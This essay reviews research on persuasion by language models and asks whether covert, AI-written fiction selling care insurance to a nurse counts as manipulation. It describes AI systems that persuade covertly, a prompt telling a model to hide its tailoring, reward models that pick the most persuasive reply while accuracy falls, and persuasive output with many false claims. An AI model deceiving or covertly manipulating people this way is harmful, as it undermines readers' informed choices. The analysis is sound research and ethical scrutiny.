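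The same project shows how often a model invents things about its reader. Eleven health professionals tried an early version with activities from their own lives, and some of the stories attributed feelings and motives to them that they had never mentioned. In one case the model turned an older woman's interest in watching sport into a competitive urge to push boundaries, which did not fit her. Researchers later checked a sample of statements from the finished system's stories against the characters' profiles. Of 34 statements about the character, 11 had no basis in the profile, though none contradicted it. A human writer could ask the nurse whether her father is proud or easygoing, but a model working from a sign-up form has to guess, and nobody will check a million stories before they go out.

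### When the narrator resembles the reader

Lu (2013), in *An Experimental Test of the Persuasive Effect of Source Similarity*, tested the effect of similarity between reader and narrator by putting personal details into an otherwise fixed, human-written blog post about a student called Kerry who takes up running. One version told this as a story, and the other gave the same advice as a list of 15 suggestions.

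At least two weeks earlier, students had answered questions about themselves in 42 categories. For some readers, Lu inserted into Kerry's post six of their answers related to running, such as how often they exercised. For others, Lu inserted six answers unrelated to running, such as their favourite T-shirt colour. The rest read about a generic Kerry. The two formats and three versions of Kerry made six groups of 25 students.

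In the story, Kerry's similarity to readers had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to start running, and it did not make them more absorbed. Similarity mattered more in the list. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers of the list rated their likelihood of starting to run at an average of 4.32 when Kerry shared running-related details with them, 4.12 when Kerry was generic and 3.04 when the shared details were irrelevant. Relevant details were significantly more persuasive than irrelevant ones, but not significantly more persuasive than none. Irrelevant details seem to have made the list less persuasive than the generic version, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers also found Kerry less credible with irrelevant similarities than with relevant ones.

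Lu suggests that readers of a list judge the adviser, so they notice whether the adviser's life is relevant to the advice, whereas readers of a story are already involved and don't examine the match. This agrees with Slater and Rouner's doubt that personal relevance does much to draw people into a story. If this explanation is right, the insurer could commission one good story for everybody instead of tailoring one to each reader. Lu makes a similar recommendation to health campaigns with limited resources.

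The experiment was too small to show whether tailoring adds to a story's effect. With 25 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 SD, far larger than the usual effect of a whole story. Tailoring could have added a useful 0.3 SD without being detected. The tests of whether likeness matters more in lists than in stories also did not reach statistical significance.

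To keep readers from feeling watched, Lu interviewed five other students and settled on six details as the most a post could contain without arousing suspicion. Lu also made unusual answers vaguer, so one reader's favourite song, an obscure one from 1968, became "some early style funky music in the 1960s". Even so, 8 of the 204 students who finished the study worked out that the blog used their answers. An operator with a full profile of the nurse may do best to use only a little of it.

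### Messages matched to personality

Researchers have tested tailoring more often on adverts and appeals without a plot than on stories, usually by matching the message to the reader's personality. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reviews mixed findings on whether this makes messages more persuasive. In support, Matz and colleagues found across seven experiments that messages a GPT model had matched to people's psychological profiles outperformed generic ones on consumer, political and health topics, and that people were sometimes willing to pay more for the product. Simchon and colleagues found that political adverts written by ChatGPT persuaded people more when they matched the reader's openness to new experiences.

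In large experiments, AI messages targeted at individuals were not always more persuasive than untargeted ones, and personalising AI conversations increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average. An earlier study by Xu and Zhao found that matching messages to personality worked only for some topics.

Xu and colleagues ran three experiments, with 618 people in all, to find out why the results vary. In the first, GPT-4 wrote adverts for a flu vaccine and a smartwatch, aimed at people high or low in openness or in conscientiousness. The prompt told the model to hide the tailoring: "The audience should not know you possess this information". The analysis covered 189 Chinese adults, who judged which advert in each pair was more persuasive. Personality made a reliable difference in only one of the four combinations of product and trait. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine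 advert aimed at them more than others did, by about 0.7 SD.

The researchers traced the failures to the adverts' content. The smartwatch advert for traditional people listed useful functions such as health data, calls and payments, while the one for artistic people described the watch as "a timepiece of art". The model had changed the argument along with the tone, and most people preferred the practical argument. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the product's main features in the prompt and varied only the style. Matching then worked for several traits and topics.

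These experiments asked people to compare two messages side by side, which makes differences more noticeable than when someone sees only one. They also measured preferences and did not compare either message with a neutral one. The result is therefore better evidence about how to tailor than about how much a single tailored message persuades. In a story, fixing the main features would mean keeping the plot the same for everyone and varying only the heroine and her surroundings. A model that could also change the plot might write the nurse a touching story about fathers and daughters that leaves out the reason to buy insurance.

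In the third experiment, people tended to prefer an outgoing tone for a music festival and a warm one for a charity appeal, whatever their own personality. Where people agree on the tone that suits a subject, the insurer does not need to know anything about the nurse. It can test several versions of Ruth's story on a sample of customers and send the most successful one to everyone.

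## What automated selection, conversation and repetition add

Testing a few versions of Ruth's story on a sample of customers is ordinary advertising practice. With a language model, the insurer could have software write a hundred drafts for the nurse alone, score them and send her the best one. The next story could respond to whatever she typed about the last. A new one could arrive every evening, and each customer could get a different text. The large experiments on these possibilities used text conversations, mostly about politics. None tested fiction, so their figures are only a rough guide to how a story might affect readers.

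Much of the evidence comes from one project, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a policy, exchanged typed messages with a model that argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, then rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points (pp).

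### Scoring many drafts and sending the best

The researchers tested automated selection with a reward model, a model that gives another model's text a score. It worked as follows:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a second copy of GPT-4o on this material to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move.
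3. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies whenever its turn came, and 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored every reply, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The participant never saw the others.
5. The participant answered, and the software repeated steps 3 and 4.

Selection can work without anyone understanding why a reply persuades. With two open models from the Llama family, which anyone can download and modify, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the much larger GPT-4o. An insurer might therefore not need a leading company's model, and could avoid whatever safeguards that company had added. Another method, training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, made no reliable difference.

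Selection added only 0.63 points for the commercial models, whose average effect was already 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. A simple calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose the true effects of a story's drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 12 drafts would beat the average draft by 1.6 points, and the best of 100 by 2.5. But the software can only estimate the true effects. If its scores correlate with them at 0.3, selection achieves 30 per cent of those gains, or about 0.5 and 0.75 points. The standard deviation and the correlation are both assumptions, but in general, writing eight times as many drafts helps less than doubling either the variety of the drafts or the accuracy of the scores.

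The insurer would also need data to train the scorer on, such as records of which readers asked for a quote after which story. The stories the scorer favoured would depend on that data. The reward model in the experiments was trained only on changes of opinion, and using it lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. A scorer could also select a new reply at every turn of a conversation, but it could select a story only once unless the app wrote it in instalments.

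### Conversation compared with a fixed text

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o instead of talking to the model. This condition is closest to Ruth's story because the reader gets a fixed text and can't reply, although the argument had no plot. The supplement to the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, gives the effects for both formats, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

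| | Immediately (pp) | After one month (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.80 (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Fixed message | 6.05 (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

Conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, and GPT-4.5 showed a similar gap of 3.6 points. A month later, conversation's advantage with GPT-4o had almost disappeared, though the estimates at that point are imprecise and conversation may still have led by a point or two. Even so, the insurer may lose little in the long run by sending the nurse a text she can't reply to.

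Smaller studies have found less immediate benefit from conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schools, and found that neither interaction nor tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The 2025 British experiments were far larger, so they are the better guide to conversation's immediate benefit.

Conversation has the advantage of revealing a person's objections. If the nurse types that insurers take months to pay, a chatbot can answer her at once. A story can't respond immediately, but the reading app collects her comments, so the next story could include a sceptical colleague whose claim goes through in a week. No experiment in this report tested that kind of delayed reply.

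People also seem to argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change it.

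Chu and Liu found the opposite with stories, where an AI label led readers to raise more objections. The two findings may be compatible, because people in a conversation argue partly to persuade the other side and give up if that seems hopeless. Readers aren't trying to persuade anyone, so they don't have that reason to hold back their doubts. If this explanation is right, an insurer could gain from openly using a chatbot but lose from disclosing that a model wrote its fiction.

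### Facts, stories and personal data

In each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. The set that consisted only of "Be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of about 8.3 points. The others named strategies from research on persuasion, and the table shows how much each raised or lowered the effect.

| Instruction to the model | Difference from the basic instruction (pp) |
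|---|---|
| Give many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories and share personal experiences | -0.02 |
| Appeal to the person's own moral values | -0.78 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | -1.53 |

The storytelling result has a standard error of 0.23, so the confidence interval runs from about -0.5 to 0.4 points. That rules out any sizeable average benefit from telling a chatbot to use stories. Conversations with that instruction still moved people by about 8 points compared with the control group, but they did no better than conversations without it.

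This result does not apply directly to Ruth's story. When a model adds an anecdote to an argument about tax, the participant already knows the model's position, has little plot to become absorbed in, and can reply at any moment. In the third experiment, the storytelling conversations contained an average of 6.9 checkable claims, compared with 4.3 under the basic instruction, so they were evidently still largely debates. The experiment shows that stories are a poor tool for improving a political argument, but it did not compare an argument with fiction.

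The success of the factual approach may matter more to the insurer. In that experiment, conversations in which the model was told to give information contained 21.8 checkable claims on average, and across instructions each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A 350-word story can't hold 20 facts about care policies and still read as a story. Many of the claims were also wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to give information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. Telling a Llama model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive, so falsehood did not seem to be what persuaded people.

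Personal data added little. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and in some experiments also nine further details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They used this data in the prompt, in training or in the reward model. It added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points achieved without it, and no method added more than one point. However, models without the data could still learn about the participant from seven rounds of conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what the data added beyond that. A story involves no such exchange, so personal data could add more there, though the direct tests of tailored stories give little sign of it.

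Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of later training. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personal data moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims these combinations produced were inaccurate.

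### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), by many of the same researchers, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

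| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also raised more money than human canvassers in a separate experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

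AI's advantage came mostly from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. AI and human fiction writers would be closer to equal in volume, because a story for a tired nurse is a page or two long whoever writes it. The contest is therefore weak evidence that an AI fiction writer would be more persuasive than a human one.

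Stories didn't clearly help the human persuaders either. In 71 per cent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stories from that of the other two methods.

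In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. However, their results on information-based instructions differ from the 2025 findings, so giving facts may not be the best approach for every model.

Most of the effect on opinions had gone by September 2026, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The insurer selling care insurance needs only one signature, so it would do best to ask for it soon after the story, before the effect fades.

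### Eight weeks of covert argument

The insurer might try to offset fading effects by sending more stories. If half of a story's effect remains after a month, as with the fixed message, the combined effect of monthly stories would approach twice that of a single story (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...). This assumes that each story works as well as the first and that its effect keeps halving every month. The experiments tested neither assumption.

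The closest test of repeated covert persuasion used a chatbot. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a question with two answers, these effects equal about 1 and 21 percentage points.

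This is the best evidence so far on covert AI persuasion in near-normal use, and it is bad news for the insurer. It also shows that the setting matters a great deal. The open conversation raised the subject with every participant, but the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. The small effect could mean that hidden arguments are weak, or that participants met few of them. Either would limit a real campaign that relied on a chatbot.

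Fiction falls between the two. The nurse chooses to open the app, as users chose to open the chatbot, but the app selects the story's subject. It can bring up care insurance every evening without waiting for her to mention it, which removes one obstacle the covert chatbot faced. She can still stop reading, though, and she might become suspicious if a fifth heroine has a frail father.

When people do encounter the hidden argument, it can apparently have a larger effect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral they found acts such as promoting a relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then discussed some of the cases with them and secretly pushed for a different rating. Where it argued for stricter judgement, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued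 for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation, which suggests they did not notice the pressure.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. But only 26 people contributed to the result for stricter judgement, so it needs a larger test before anyone relies on its size.

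### From one reader to a whole population

A large effect on readers can still be a small effect on the public. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps for this reason: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. For a story, the calculation can be written as:

average shift = share reached × share who finish × effect on finishers × share of the effect that lasts

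Suppose the insurer wants to improve opinions of care insurance among all adults in a country, and each reader gets one story.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 10% | Assumed |
| Share who finish | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect on finishers | 6.05 pp | Measured, for a 200-word political message |
| Share that lasts one month | 50% | Measured, for the same message |

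The result is 0.10 × 0.50 × 6.05 × 0.50, or about 0.15 points on a 100-point scale. In a population of a million, 50,000 people finish the story and are on average 3 points more favourable a month later. The other 950,000 don't change. Both measured inputs are stand-ins, because they come from arguments rather than fiction.

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, but some inputs could plausibly vary more than others. The next table shows this by changing one input at a time.

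| Input changed | Low and high values | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1% and 50% | 0.015 and 0.76 |
| Share who finish | 20% and 80% | 0.06 and 0.24 |
| Effect on finishers | Half and double | 0.08 and 0.30 |
| Share that lasts | 14% and 50% | 0.04 and 0.15 |

The number of people the fiction reaches matters more to its total influence than how well it is written. A little-known reading app might reach one adult in a hundred, while a feature inside a popular phone or chatbot could reach half the country. That is a fiftyfold difference, and no known improvement in writing has an effect that large. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

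By the same calculation, if tailoring added 0.43 points to the story's effect on people who finish it, the average shift would rise from 0.151 to 0.162 points. The insurer could achieve the same increase with a generic story by reaching 10.7 per cent of adults instead of 10 per cent. Selection with a reward model, at the average gain of 2.32 points for the two Llama models, would have the same effect as raising reach to 13.8 per cent. Tailoring could matter more if it made people more likely to open or finish the story, but parents in the climate experiment were no more likely to keep reading letters from their own child than letters from a stranger.

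The average change in opinion can also be the wrong measure. The insurer makes money when people buy policies, whether or not the public likes insurance. If one in 200 people who finished the story bought a policy (another assumption), the insurer would sell 250 policies per million adults. Those sales could easily cover the cost of generating the text, even though average opinion had hardly changed.

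### Missing influence or unseen influence

Some writers think the laboratory results have little bearing on persuasion outside studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-persuade experts. Tadepalli argues that if the technology worked outside studies, its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. The essay's subtitle gives the reason: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

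The way researchers run these experiments supports this view. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies of AI persuasion measure attitudes after enforced exposure. Paid participants in the contest with the debaters spent a median of 14 minutes on it, and few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot. When the eight-week experiment removed the enforcement, most of the effect disappeared.

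Fiction partly solves the problem of getting people to listen, because people look for stories in their spare time and pay for them. A reader who would close a chatbot's argument about care insurance might finish Ruth's story. Tadepalli's objection therefore applies less to a popular storytelling app than to a political chatbot, although an app would first have to become popular.

The other reply is that nobody would see the influence if it existed. Campaigns and covert operations already use AI in two-way text conversations, according to reports that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite, but this does not show that the conversations persuade people. A television advert is public, so journalists and rivals can criticise it. When AI agents secretly took part in a Reddit forum for an experiment, their comments were still on a public site, so *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) could examine their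 persuasive tactics afterwards. Outsiders could not collect a million private stories in the same way, and two colleagues who compared theirs would find different plots.

How much the lack of evidence proves depends on the size of the effect. A campaign that moved a whole country by 5 points would show up in opinion polls or sales figures even if no outsider ever saw the texts, so the lack of evidence is a reason to doubt influence on that scale. It is almost no reason to doubt a shift of 0.15 points. If people's answers have an SD of 25 points, two polls would each need more than 400,000 respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a change. If the calculation above is right, no effect would be visible, as Tadepalli reports, whether or not someone is running a campaign like the insurer's.

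The eight-week experiment avoids the problem of visibility because the researchers ran the covert chatbot themselves and knew who had used it. They still found very little effect, which is a stronger reason for doubt than the absence of public scandals. But this was one experiment on one policy, and the chatbot tried to persuade people only when the subject came up. An app company could run the equivalent test for stories at any time by withholding the insurer's plot from a random tenth of its readers and comparing sales, but only the company would know the result.

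## What separates legitimate storytelling from covert persuasion

If a journalist exposed the scheme, the insurer could reply that storytellers have always persuaded people without arguing. The parable of the Good Samaritan makes a case for helping strangers by describing a man who does. Brown and Singhal's *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Messages Through the Popular Media* describes *Sonamoni*, a Bangladeshi film in which parents use oral rehydration therapy to save a baby who fell ill from polluted pond water. Few people would call either story manipulation.

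Both stories appeal to emotion, and people absorbed in them may raise fewer objections, so these features can't fully explain what is wrong with the insurer's story. Its power to persuade can't either, since Rahmani and colleagues found that ordinary entertainment changed opinions about as much as stories commissioned to do so. Emotion can even improve judgment. If the nurse has avoided thinking about a third fall, a story that frightens her a little may help her see her situation more accurately.

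Philosophers have looked for a more specific fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) introduces the problem with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. People commonly call all these tactics manipulation, so a good definition should cover them but exclude the parable.

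### Bypassing reason

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if, as people imagine, a message too brief to notice could make someone buy a drink. Ruth's story doesn't bypass reason, because the nurse has to follow the plot, see that the colleague's policy made the difference and compare Ruth's life with her own. Irving's tactics don't qualify either, because Tonya can think about her guilt before she gives in to it. On this strict reading, hardly anything that people call manipulation would count.

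A looser reading counts any non-rational influence on a decision, which covers too much. It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does, dressing well for a job interview, and nearly every novel. A defender could reply that appropriate emotions are part of good reasoning, but would then need a way to tell which emotions are appropriate, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

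### Trickery

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a way to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. He argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters less to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and groundless jealousy.

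This account works well for stories. *Sonamoni* makes parents afraid of polluted water, but that fear fits the danger. Ruth's story would be trickery if it made the nurse more afraid of waiting lists than the real waits justify. It could also trick her without a false sentence by keeping her attention on the waiting list and away from the price of the policy, which absorbing fiction is well suited to do.

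Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether an influence is manipulative. Noggle (1996) holds that the influencer's own standards do. On this view, an insurer that sincerely thought every family needed a policy would not be manipulating anyone, however exaggerated the fear it provoked. If the standards are objective, the same insurer could manipulate people through an honest mistake.

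A more serious objection is that some manipulation involves no trick. When Irving threatens to sulk, Tonya may be right to believe him. Noggle has since argued that this kind of pressure also works through a mistake, because the target gives in against her own better judgement, but it isn't clear that all such pressure does. This objection matters less for fiction than for a chatbot that can nag, because a short story puts little pressure on the reader.

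### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decision in a hidden way, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting their decision.

Concealment matters because people can usually allow for influences they know about. If the nurse knew an insurer had paid for the story, she could ask why the colleague's carer arrived so promptly. Susser and colleagues observe that people who find out they have been manipulated feel "played", because they realise they did not understand their own motives at the time.

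They also explain that personal data make manipulation easier because, besides the unreliable mental shortcuts most people share, each person has particular fears and circumstances that someone could use. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts. The father's two falls are a vulnerability of this kind, and the insurer builds its plot around them.

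Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* offers counterexamples in which nothing is hidden. In one, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

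Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment. Once people know about an influence, they can take it into account, so strictly speaking no one has manipulated them. Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. If one nurse in ten guessed that an insurer was behind Ruth's story, the company would have manipulated nine of them and not the tenth, though it treated all ten the same way. Klenk also sees a political danger, because if awareness were enough to end manipulation, governments could tell the public to be more careful and leave the manipulators alone.

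Researchers also disagree about the harm manipulation does. Susser and colleagues hold that it threatens autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The nurse might buy the policy because of a hidden influence and still be acting entirely on her own values.

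### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's alternative focuses on why the influencer chose the method. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons for it. The insurer may sincerely believe that the nurse would benefit from a policy, but it still acts manipulatively if it didn't choose the story to show her why. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness" but switched to "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the first term suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully.

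This account suits automated writing better than the others do. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, for instance, scored replies only by how far they were likely to move opinion. A company that selected stories in this way would be indifferent to reasons by design, even if nobody there wanted to mislead anyone. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intention may have to say that software that tries many versions and keeps whichever sells most doesn't manipulate, or does so only in a looser sense. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that people with no bad intentions may manipulate others unwittingly when they use generative AI.

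One objection to Klenk's definition is that it covers far too much. Klenk accepts that it includes parents who coax small children without explaining why, and officials who put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. It may even include coercion. A novelist who wants readers to cry, and doesn't care whether the plot gives them any reason to, seems to qualify too. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, and that we need a separate theory to determine when it is. This is consistent, but it means we can't distinguish the novelist from the insurer by the definition alone.

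One way to separate legitimate storytelling from covert persuasion is by what the audience has accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives playing on emotions in drama as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all, like a feint in sport. People who go to a tragedy expect the playwright to work on their feelings. The nurse expected something similar when she opened the app, but not that anyone would use her feelings to sell her a policy.

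### A definition for generative AI

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, define when text produced by a model is rationally persuasive and when it is manipulative. Text is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Neither definition mentions the intent of the model or its operator, so both apply equally to software that nobody designed to deceive.

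El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Someone who doesn't know about a child's allergy might use good reasons to persuade the parent to cook a nutritious meal that contains the allergen. The outcome is harmful even though the process was sound. Conversely, a manipulative story might lead the nurse to a policy that serves her father well. On their view, the manipulation would still have wronged her to some extent.

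They admit that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session. The distinction is even harder to apply to fiction. Ruth's story contains little evidence, and its single vivid case may exploit the known tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. *Sonamoni* also relies on a vivid case. If the two differ, it is in whether they are likely to lead people to make worse decisions.

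Researchers can test whether a story helps readers choose, and Krause and Rucker's phone experiment comes close to doing so. If a story makes a weak product more appealing and a strong one less appealing, its readers are choosing less well than people who saw only the facts. An insurer could run the same test with a good policy and a poor one. If readers of Ruth's story were equally likely to buy either policy, it would be hard to argue that the story helped them choose.

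### The ethics of drama with a message

People who make educational dramas have faced these questions for decades. In 1993, when more than 50 developing countries had projects that mixed entertainment with education, Brown and Singhal argued that using popular media to persuade people is not in itself unethical. They wrote that persuasion is a necessary part of a free society, and that removing every film and programme with persuasive influence would leave little to watch.

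In *Popular Media and Social Change*, Singhal (2007) defends the practice with a case from India. In the radio soap opera *Tinka Tinka Sukh*, the heroine kills herself after her husband abuses her over an inadequate dowry. In 1996 the broadcaster received a poster-sized letter from the village of Lutsaan with the signatures and thumbprints of 184 people, and listeners there actively opposed dowry. The letter shows people responding together to a story they had all heard, though one village's letter can't show how much the programme changed opinions in general.

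Brown and Singhal find it hard to say who should decide which messages are good for people. They define a "prosocial" message as one that promotes what most members of a society consider desirable, but this definition helps little when a society is divided. In 1972 an episode of the American comedy *Maude* dealt with abortion, and some viewers thought it prosocial while others found it highly offensive. Brown and Singhal don't trust governments or commercial sponsors to settle such questions alone. They look to public debate, which depends on the public being able to see the programme.

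Audiences can also reject the intended lesson. The Indian series *Hum Log* included a self-sacrificing mother whose suffering was meant to warn against women's subservience, but 80 per cent of female viewers saw her as a positive role model. Brown and Singhal treat this as a risk of the method, but it is also a sign that viewers kept some independence. An app that collects a reader's comments could reduce that independence by writing the next story to correct the reader's interpretation.

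Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, ask whether it is ethical to use a technique that works only if it stays hidden. They contrast stories that help people understand an issue with stories that push them towards one side. The first kind might include several characters with different views, and would work just as well if the audience knew its purpose. In the second, the writer might choose a heroine who comes round to the preferred view, and leave out the values on the other side. Ruth's story closely fits the second kind.

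However, Green and Appel's review suggests that stories may persuade without concealment. If that holds for care insurance, the insurer can't claim it had to hide its role to tell an effective story.

Dahlstrom and Ho suggest that persuading people through stories is easier to justify when nearly everyone shares the goal, as with escaping a tornado, than when people's values conflict, as with abortion. Audiences' expectations of the speaker also matter, since people expect a press officer to promote an employer but expect a scientist to be objective. By these standards, the insurer has a weak case, because whether families or the state should pay for care is a political question, and readers don't expect a storytelling app to speak for a company with a stake in the answer.

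### Six questions to ask about a story

The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes people don't have to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature of an influence that prompted a complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. The theories and the debate about drama suggest six such questions.

**Does the reader know that someone is trying to persuade her?** To find out, it would be better to ask a sample of readers afterwards what they thought the story was for than to rely on a notice in the app's terms. People skip notices, and they often miss a story's purpose, as Baskar and colleagues' readers did.

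**Does the reader know who is behind the story?** Dahlstrom and Ho quote a 1963 statement by the US broadcasting regulator that listeners "are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". The same sample of readers could say who they thought had paid for the story.

**Are the factual claims true?** Ruth can be fictional, but readers may believe what her story says about waiting times. A story can also mislead without stating anything false. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of a story about an unvaccinated person who develops polio, which could be accurate in every detail and still describe a worst case. To check the nurse's story, someone would compare the colleague's wait for a carer with the insurer's records. The story is misleading if the carer arrives on Monday but only one claim in fifty goes that smoothly.

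**Did she agree to this use of her data?** The nurse told the app about her father to get stories she would enjoy. That doesn't give an insurer permission to build an advert around his falls.

**Does the story exploit a weakness?** This is the hardest question, because the same fact can reveal both a need and a weakness. The father's falls give the nurse a good reason to consider insurance but also make her easy to frighten. The story's timing would provide some evidence. If the software has learned to send it after a night shift because tired readers buy more, the company is profiting from her tiredness. Another test would be to tell buyers how the company chose their story, then count how many cancel.

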